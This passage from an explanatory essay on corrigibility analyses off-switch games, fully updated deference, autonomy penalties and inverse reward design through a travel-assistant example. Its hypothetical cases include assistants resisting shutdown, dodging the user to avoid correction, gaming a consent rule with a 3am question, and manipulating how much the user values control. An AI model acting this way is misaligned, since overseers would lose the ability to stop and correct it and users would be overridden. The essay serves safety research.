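The numbers in these games are deliberately extreme. If the sign error occurred less than about 6 per cent of the time, the human could get a positive average without any button. Even then, a hard-coded rule that the machine couldn't avoid would do better at any error rate above zero. The robot in Freedman and Gleave's 100-round game ignores a shutdown order but drops the harmful action. Carey's faulty machine carries out the harmful action, so Freedman and Gleave's hope for a milder failure doesn't apply here.

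Carey also criticises Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, in which a robot obeys its first few orders and checks whether its model can account for them. Suppose a programming error makes the travel assistant treat "hold this seat" and "buy this seat" as the same action, and it always buys. The user asks it to hold a seat ten times. The assistant predicts each order perfectly, passes the test, and then keeps buying seats on its own initiative. If shutting down were one of the two confused actions, the assistant could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

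Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, which works even if there are large errors elsewhere. The module must be able to override the rest of the system, which should have no incentive to remove or ignore it and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within an assistance game but does not provide one. The counterexamples suggest that the override is easier to build than the incentives, since the rule that forced a shutdown worked until the machine bypassed it.

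### When the assistant expects to become certain

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the robot in the off-switch game might disable its switch if it could learn about the human's preferences in some other way. The problem of *fully updated deference* is a general version of this worry. An agent that defers only to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can, and it can foresee this.

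Suppose the travel assistant gives each flight a probability of 0.5 and can't ask questions. The user tells it to stop because she will book the flight herself, which is worth 6. Booking now is worth −5, so the assistant stops. Now suppose it could ignore her, read her messages until it knows which flight she wants, and then book it. If the delay and intrusion lower her payoff by *k*, this is worth 10 − *k*, and the assistant ignores her whenever *k* is below 4. It is as uncertain as before, but it now expects to resolve the uncertainty without her help.

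If her messages pointed to the right flight only 90 per cent of the time, ignoring her would be worth 7 − *k*, and the assistant would obey if *k* were above 1. Whether it obeys therefore depends on how reliable its other information is and how much trouble it causes by getting that information.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about the argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the problem, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. The post explains the argument with a much more powerful AI, which thinks people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off.

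The AI now thinks that red paperclips and yellow staples are equally likely to be what people want. Making one of them at random, or an equal mixture of both, would achieve half of the maximum value on average. If people would achieve more than half by themselves, letting them switch the AI off looks better. But the AI expects to do better still by refusing to switch off, finding out which item people want, and making that. People actually want neither, and they can no longer stop it.

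Russell objects that an AI could be sure of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. The AI he describes starts with a weak belief about the goal, and acts cautiously and asks permission while that belief improves. Even if its initial belief rules out people's exact goal, he thinks they will probably do far better than they could by themselves, as long as it includes a goal close enough to give them 99.9 per cent of the possible value.

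He also argues that refusing to switch off and continuing to observe is an action like any other, so the AI should propose it and let people decide. The AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. He would see no problem with continuing to observe if it were guaranteed to be harmless.

Under Russell's second argument, the assistant in the travel example asks whether it may keep reading the user's messages. If she refuses, an assistant that trusts her judgement concludes that continuing is worth less than 6 to her, and stops. But it can conclude this only if its model includes some reason for her refusal, such as privacy. If the model covers only flights and her time, it implies that she would be better off letting the assistant continue, so the assistant has to treat her refusal as a mistake. Russell's reply therefore works when the assistant's model is broad enough, which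 his first argument also requires.

Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows how to write down such a starting belief. He expects that under any rule people can currently state, an AI that has seen all the evidence worth collecting would end up with an average goal far from what people value. The AI doesn't have to be absolutely certain for this to happen, because it stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort. It can foresee that point, so it will protect itself from shutdown beforehand.

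Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than a full description of them, so learning them is progress. But he thinks that if the rule were perfect, nobody would need to stop the AI, and if it were imperfect, nobody would be able to. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement comes down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that people can't correct.

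If the assistant's starting belief includes the user's true goal and its model of her is sound, it may well serve her better by ignoring an instruction to stop than she would serve herself, at least by the payoffs in its model. To that extent, fully updated deference is a problem with the model rather than with uncertainty itself. But people want an off switch mainly in case the model is wrong, and an assistant that obeys the switch only when its model is right offers little protection then. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still holds despite Russell's reply.

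The objection is weaker for an assistant with limited powers. For it to apply, the travel assistant would need to plan several steps ahead, have another way to learn what the user wants, and be able to carry on after she told it to stop. If she can revoke its access to her bank account, it gains nothing by ignoring her. Goal uncertainty can therefore be useful for a long time in systems with limited powers, but it offers much less assurance about systems that can resist being stopped.

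### What a penalty does once the assistant is certain

An explicit autonomy term stays in the objective whatever the assistant learns about the user's goal, so the travel assistant with a penalty of 2 still asks at *p* = 1. But the assistant weighs the penalty against its own estimate of the benefit of overriding the user, and an assistant that is certain of the user's goal may badly overestimate that benefit.

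In the earlier example the user wants the train, but suppose the assistant is certain that she wants the morning flight. If it can't ask her, it books the flight unless the penalty is above 4. If it also believes that only one seat is left and that she would miss the trip without it, a loss of 20, then even a penalty of 25 is too small to stop it, because booking is worth −15 to the assistant and leaving the job to her is worth −20.

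In Carey's game, the machine with the sign error has an expected gain of up to 54 from ignoring a shutdown order, so a penalty for disobedience would have to exceed that. Even a penalty of 1,000 would not ensure that people could stop the machine, as its designer wanted, if it could bypass the button. The penalty applies only to disobeying an order to stop, and the machine would never receive one.

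The travel assistant could exploit the same gap between a rule's wording and its purpose. Suppose the penalty applies unless the assistant has sent the user a question, and it sends one at three in the morning that treats silence as consent. If the message doesn't wake her, the assistant expects the full 10 from booking. It expects only 9 from asking a genuine question, because that takes some of her time. An assistant that is certain of her goal therefore prefers to send the question at three in the morning.

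The penalty gives a certain assistant a reason only to do whatever counts as asking. An uncertain assistant has a better reason to ask properly, because it needs the answer. At *p* = 0.5, it would gain nothing from a question that the user never reads, and booking afterwards would still be worth −5. A question that she understands and answers is worth 9, so the uncertain assistant has a reason to make the question clear and send it when she will see it.

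A more careful designer could require the user's explicit approval, but the assistant could still describe the booking misleadingly, or ask so often that she approves everything. A hard limit, which no expected benefit can outweigh, is no better if the assistant can get around it in the same ways. The limit also needs a mechanism that the assistant can't alter, which Carey wants the verified module to provide.

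### Ways to keep the assistant uncertain

One way to avoid false certainty is to give the assistant a broader initial belief. Suppose the designer adds the morning train to the list with a starting probability of 2 per cent and gives each flight 49 per cent. The four clues are just as likely from a morning train passenger as from a morning flyer, so they don't change the ratio of those two probabilities. However many such clues the assistant sees, its probability for the morning flight never rises above 49/51, or about 0.961. That is below the threshold of 0.967, so the assistant keeps asking. Any starting probability for the train above 1/59, or about 1.7 per cent, has the same effect.

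The designer has to think of the train first. Adding a general "something else" option helps only if it explains the clues as well as the leading goal does. If the assistant considers early alarms and early taxis no more likely under "something else" than under an evening flight, the probability of "something else" shrinks with every clue. If this option starts at 2 per cent, the assistant books after four clues, just as it did before.

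Considering every possible goal would avoid this, but Carey points out that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors. In a reply to a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a co-author makes a similar point about models of human behaviour, saying that better cognitive science can reduce their errors but almost certainly can't eliminate them. The co-author therefore prefers systems that tolerate errors, perhaps by staying unsure which model of the user is right.

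A designer could also set a floor on the probability of "something else", say 4 per cent. Booking the morning flight would then be worth at most 8.8, and the assistant would always ask. The floor is in effect an explicit autonomy term, because the designer sets it in advance and no evidence can lower it. When the assistant would otherwise be nearly certain, the floor works like a penalty of 1.2 for booking without asking.

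The floor's advantage over a flat penalty is that its effect grows with the harm a mistake would do. If a wrong booking is worth −*L*, a floor of 4 per cent lowers the value of booking by 0.04 × (10 + *L*), which is 0.4 for a booking the user can cancel for free and 8 for one where *L* is 190. The assistant would make the first booking without asking and check with the user before making the second. But this requires a good estimate of how bad a mistake would be, and the floor makes the assistant ask needlessly when its evidence really is conclusive.

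Uncertainty can also return because people change their minds. A standard hidden-goal MDP keeps the goal fixed throughout an episode, but a designer can allow it to change. Suppose the user has just named a flight, and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that she switches to the other one. After *n* days, the probability that she still wants the flight she named is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^*n*

This is 0.971 after three days and 0.961 after four, so the assistant can book without asking for three days and should check again on the fourth. Under this model, her consent expires without the designer having to write a rule about when.

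If the user often changes her mind, the assistant may never become certain. If each clue favours the morning flight 3 to 1 and the chance that she switches between clues is above about 6.5 per cent, the possibility of a switch offsets the clues and the odds never reach 29 to 1. The assistant would keep asking even if she wanted the train, but only because the clues are weak. With stronger clues, it would book the wrong ticket as before. If its score depends on what she wants at the time of booking, it also gains by steering her towards whichever flight is easier to get.

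Some preferences are hard to infer however long the assistant watches. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes an *inference ceiling*, which arises when every action that is best for the user's true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose *k* actions are equally good for the true goal and *m* for the other, with *k* no larger than *m*, and that a perfectly rational user picks among the best actions at random. If the assistant starts with a probability *b* for the true goal, then after seeing one of the shared actions its probability is

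*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*k*)

With *b* = 0.5, *k* = 1 and *m* = 2, this probability is only 2/3, even though the user made no mistake. A second and third observation of the same kind would raise it to 4/5 and then 8/9. If the two goals have the same best actions, *k* equals *m* and the probability never changes.

The paper treats the ceiling as a defect because it prevents the assistant from learning the true goal. The ceiling can also keep the assistant asking, as the morning train did when it was on the list, but only while the user can tell it something it can't learn by observation. If the assistant finds a train ticket in her email, it no longer needs to ask. If she hasn't decided how to travel, she can't answer, so asking only wastes her time and the assistant behaves like one that cannot ask.

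## Treating the value of autonomy as one of the unknowns

An assistant that is unsure only about which flight the user wants ignores how much she values booking it herself. An assistant with a fixed penalty for overriding her relies on the designer's guess about that value. In a third design, the assistant is unsure of this value as well as the goal. It holds a belief over pairs (θ, *v*), where θ is the user's goal and *v* is what she gains from deciding or acting for herself, and it updates this belief from what she says and does.

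### Asking who should book

In the invented example, the user gains *v* only by booking the flight herself. Suppose the travel assistant knows which flight she wants but thinks *v* is equally likely to be 0 or 8.

| What the assistant does | Worth if *v* = 0 | Worth if *v* = 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the flight | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the booking to her | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Asks if she wants to book it herself, then does as she says | 9 | 13 | 11 |

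The assistant asks, although it has no doubt about the flight. If she says she likes booking her own flights, it knows *v* is 8. Leaving the job to her is then worth 14 and booking 10, so it leaves this booking and later ones to her, even though it is no longer uncertain. If she says she doesn't mind, it books from then on without asking. An assistant that defers only to learn what she wants stops once it is certain, but one that knows she prefers to do the booking still has a reason to leave it to her.

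A designer who uses a fixed penalty might set it at 4, the average of the two values. Booking would then look as good as leaving the job to her, and she would get 10 on average either way. If the assistant learns *v* instead, she gets 11 on the first trip and 12 on each later one.

An answer about the flight helps with one trip, while an answer about *v* can help with many. Let *q* be the probability that *v* is 8. For a single trip, the assistant asks about *v* when *q* is between 0.25 and 0.75. If it expects ten trips and a stable preference, it asks when *q* is between 0.025 and 0.975. At *q* = 0.2, an assistant that considers only the current trip books every flight without asking, so if this user does mind, it may never find out.

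If the assistant also doesn't know which flight she wants, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, it should first ask who will book. This is worth 10.5 on average, compared with 10 for asking about the flight first, because half the time she will book it herself and the assistant won't need to ask about the flight.

She is less protected when the assistant is uncertain about *v* than when it knows *v*. Take the assistant that can ignore an instruction to stop, read her messages at a loss of *k* to her, and then act on what it finds. If it knows that *v* is 8, stopping is worth 14 and ignoring her is worth at most 14 − *k*, so it stops. If *v* could still be 0 or 8 and her messages would reveal which, ignoring her is worth 12 − *k* and stopping is worth 10, so it ignores her when *k* is below 2. This is the problem of fully updated deference again, because the assistant overrides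 her to find out whether she minds. Her instruction is evidence that she does, but even if it raises *q* to 0.9, the assistant still ignores her when *k* is below 0.4. To prevent this, *v* would have to include the value of being obeyed as well as that of booking the flight.

### Correction as a preference and correction as information

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a similar choice of designs in *IRL and VOI* (inverse reinforcement learning and value of information), a note on the website Arbital. A robot has to deliver an item and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the user wants it at home and a 40 per cent chance that she wants it at the office. The right delivery is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot's simple algorithm finds the reward function that best explains her behaviour so far, then maximises that function.

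One route to her home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch. If she sees the robot going the wrong way, she will correct it. But under the robot's current reward function, her home is certainly the right destination, and meeting her creates a 40 per cent chance that it will end up at the office instead. The robot would therefore lose up to 0.4 in reward on a detour to avoid her.

Christiano gives two remedies. The first is for the robot to learn its user's preferences about how it behaves, just as it learns where she wants her deliveries. She would obviously say no if asked whether the robot should avoid her so that she can't correct it. The second is to define the robot's goal as the expected utility given everything it will ever observe. Passing the restaurant is then worth 1 and avoiding her 0.6, so the robot would give up to 0.4 to meet her.

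He thinks both remedies are workable and that a robot needs at least one. The first is more ad hoc, but easier to adapt to machines with limited memory and computing power. The second is more principled, but it is hard to compute in general and raises difficult questions about how to weigh possible preferences against each other.

The two robots behave differently once they are sure that she wants the item at home. The second has nothing left to learn from her, so it has a reason to avoid her if it thinks she might correct it by mistake. The first still won't avoid her, because it knows she would object. Christiano expects this kind of corrigibility to be fairly robust, because even a rough model of a person should predict that she wants her robot to turn off when she presses the button.

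In his account, people have no fundamental interest in how the robot works, and the preferences it learns serve as robust instructions. The *v* in the travel example is something the user cares about for its own sake. In both cases, the assistant's restraint depends on learning the preference correctly, not on doubt about the goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility the only target instead of having it learned alongside everything else a person wants, partly because human values are so complex to specify.

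### Reading a designer's penalty as evidence

A designer who has written a penalty has also given the assistant information about *v*. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, which the robot should interpret in light of the situations she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a given function if it leads to good behaviour in those situations, judged by her true aims:

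P(*w̃* | *w\**, *M*) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in *M*)

Here *w̃* is the reward she wrote, *w\** is the one she really wants, *M* is the environment she designed for, and β measures how good a designer she is. The robot starts with a belief about *w\** and updates it using this formula.

Suppose a designer tests the travel assistant only on trips where it knows the flight and can ask the user. She considers penalties of 0, 2 and 5 for booking unasked, and chooses 2. In her tests, the assistant books unasked if the penalty is 0 and asks if it is 2 or 5. Suppose an unapproved booking really takes *v* away from the user, where *v* was initially equally likely to be 0, 2 or 5, and β is 1. The formula then gives these values probabilities of 19, 37 and 44 per cent. The designer's choice of 2 is evidence that *v* isn't 0, but it hardly distinguishes 2 from 5, because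 both penalties produce the same behaviour in her tests.

The difference matters when the assistant meets a user it can't ask. Leaving the booking to her is worth 6, and booking is worth 10 − *v*. The assistant books if it takes the penalty literally, which makes booking worth 8, or if it averages over its new belief, which makes booking worth about 7.1. If it plans for the worst of the three values, booking is worth 5, so it leaves the booking to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this last, cautious kind of planning because a robot that maximises the average reward acts as if it were certain of that average.

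They tested the method in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, but forgets to account for lava. On test maps that are 5 per cent lava, a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. A robot using the method takes into account that a reward penalising lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original maps, so it goes round. It avoided lava even without a way to label lava as such, though it did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

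The true reward can also be subtler than any reward the designer could write. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set she chooses from. So her flat penalty could be evidence that users mind unapproved bookings only when they can't cancel them, provided the assistant's initial belief allows for this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that cautious planning makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. In the travel example, the assistant leaves the booking to users who would gladly have handed it over. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. But the designer can say only what she wants for users in general, so the assistant still has to find out what each user wants.

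### Assistants that learn how much initiative each user wants

Sun and colleagues rewarded an agent for following each user's stated wishes about questions. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, built an assistant that adjusts to feedback on five kinds of preference: timing, priorities, communication style, context, and how much control the user keeps. A preference about control might be, for example, a wish to be asked before any purchase over $50.

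They first trained a small language model on what people in general might want. GPT-4.1 simulated a week of activities for each of 1,000 invented people, based on US census statistics, and reacted to the assistant's offers as each person might. This produced about 100,000 training examples.

The assistant then adapts to its actual user. She can accept, reject or ignore each offer, rate it from 1 to 5 on each kind of preference, and add a comment. If she rejects an offer or gives any rating below 3, the assistant compares its internal activations for the unwanted reply with those for her description of what she wanted. It adds the difference to its activations in later conversations, more strongly if she repeats the complaint. The model's weights don't change, so this can run on a phone.

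The untrained model's decisions to step in or stay silent matched the simulated user's wishes 15 per cent of the time. Training on the invented people raised this to 74 per cent. Adapting to the individual added about 10 percentage points in unfamiliar activities, but this gain was not statistically significant, and the quality ratings did not change. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from learning what people generally want.

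The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced GPT-4.1, agreement on timing fell from 0.88 to 0.55, and the quality rating fell from 0.92 to 0.62 out of 1.

Thirty-four people then compared personalised and ordinary replies to everyday situations, and preferred the personalised reply 62 per cent of the time. Their comments often favoured replies that left them in control, such as by asking before acting. In a second test, people on average rated an assistant that adapted higher for trust and satisfaction than one that didn't. Xuan and colleagues treat both results as descriptive because the study was too small to settle which assistant was better.

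These scores combine several kinds of preference, so they don't show how well the assistant learned *v* in particular. The assistant also stores a direction and a strength for each preference instead of a probability distribution, so it can't directly calculate whether asking about *v* is worthwhile. The stored strength fades when recent feedback doesn't support it. If a user complains once about an unapproved purchase and the assistant then behaves well, she may have no reason to comment again, and the stored preference could fade until the assistant makes another unapproved purchase. A Bayesian belief about *v* would not weaken just because she had stopped complaining.

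### Preferences that choices do not reveal

The user's booking history from before she had an assistant contains no evidence about *v*. If she takes over a booking that the assistant was about to complete correctly, that choice is much more informative about *v*, since she could have let the assistant finish.

Even then, her choices may not show what she wants on reflection. She might accept every offer to book because she is tired in the evenings, although she would prefer to keep planning her own trips. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) analyses an economic model of this kind of temptation, in which a person first decides which options to leave on a menu and later picks from the menu while tempted. Milli proves that an algorithm that ignores temptation cannot recover the person's preferences about menus.

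The algorithm can recover them by asking her to compare menus directly. For *n* options, the number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to *n*² log *n*, or *n* log *n* for an approximate answer. The travel assistant could ask her, when she has nothing to book, whether she wants it to offer to book her holidays at all. If she says no, it has learned something that her acceptances did not reveal. The method assumes that she can foresee how she will be tempted, which not everyone can.

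A single number may also be the wrong way to describe what she values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences don't capture the full meaning of human values, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. For example, a user who would never let software sign a contract for her, whatever the benefit, has no finite *v* for that decision.

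Another user may have a low *v* because she hasn't considered what she will lose by delegating. Suppose that after years of help she has become bad at booking flights, so booking one herself is worth 2 instead of 6. If the assistant is unavailable for one trip in twenty, she loses 0.2 per trip on average, but she gains 4 on nearly every trip by delegating. The loss of skill therefore gives the assistant little reason to hold back. A student who has an assistant write all her essays could lose far more, because writing them is how she learns.

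A designer can count such losses as part of the outcome, alongside the finished booking or essay. Raising *v* above the user's own valuation is harder to defend, because the designer is then deciding for her how much she should decide for herself, which is the kind of interference *v* is supposed to prevent.

### When the assistant changes the preference it is learning

The assistant's actions may also change how much the user values control. Tang and colleagues note that even help the user can reject may shape her choices and make her overly reliant. An assistant that plans ahead can exploit this, and whether it raises or lowers the value she places on control depends on a detail of the reward function that otherwise makes no difference.

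Suppose *v* is 8. The designer can add *v* when the user books, which makes leaving the booking to the user worth 14 and having the assistant book worth 10. Or the designer can subtract *v* when the assistant books, which makes the same two options worth 6 and 2. Leaving it to the user is worth 4 more in both cases, so for a fixed *v* the two versions always make the same choice.

The two versions can lead to different behaviour if *v* can change. Suppose each booking by the assistant lowers *v* by 4, because the user gets used to it. Under the second version, leaving five bookings to her is worth 5 × 6 = 30, while making all five is worth 2 + 6 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 38. The assistant therefore overrides her until she no longer minds. Under the first version, it leaves all five to her and gets 70. But that version also rewards the assistant for raising *v*. If a user was happy to delegate, the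 assistant could persuade her that booking her own flights is enjoyable, and then leave the bookings to her.

Scoring every trip by the value she held at the start removes both incentives. In the second version, each booking would then be worth 2 to the assistant, no matter how used to it she became. But she may have good reasons to change her mind, for example because the assistant has proved reliable, and an assistant that kept using her old preference would go on leaving her a job she no longer wants. The designer has to decide which changes count, and the mathematics of learning *v* doesn't determine that choice.

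### Hard limits around a learned weight

These failures are the main argument for constraining a learned weight with limits that the weight can't change. An estimate of *v* can be wrong, and the assistant may have contributed to the error. The permission ledger that Tang and colleagues propose doesn't depend on that estimate. In the five-trip example, an assistant that needs approval for each booking can't wear down her resistance by booking without approval, though it might still wear it down by asking repeatedly.

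A limit also holds when a large expected benefit would outweigh *v*, as it can outweigh a fixed penalty.

The argument against limits is that they ignore what the assistant has learned. A user who doesn't mind unapproved bookings loses 1 every time the assistant asks for approval, or 50 over fifty bookings. Banning such bookings also prevents the assistant from seeing how she reacts to one, which would tell it something about *v*. And the designer still has to guess what users value when choosing what to restrict.

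The strength of each argument depends on *D*, the user's loss when the assistant wrongly decides that she doesn't mind. A compulsory question takes 1 from her but saves her *D* if the assistant is wrong, so it is worth requiring if the assistant is wrong more often than 1 time in *D*. For the flight, *D* is 4, the gap between 14 and 10, so the question is worth requiring only if more than a quarter of the assistant's confident judgements about *v* are wrong. For a decision where *D* is 100, such as selling a house, an error rate above 1 per cent is enough.

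That favours setting a few limits on serious and irreversible actions and using the learned weight for everything else. The user should be able to loosen some of these limits, for example by authorising a type of purchase in advance, but the assistant should not be able to loosen them just because it has concluded that she would agree.
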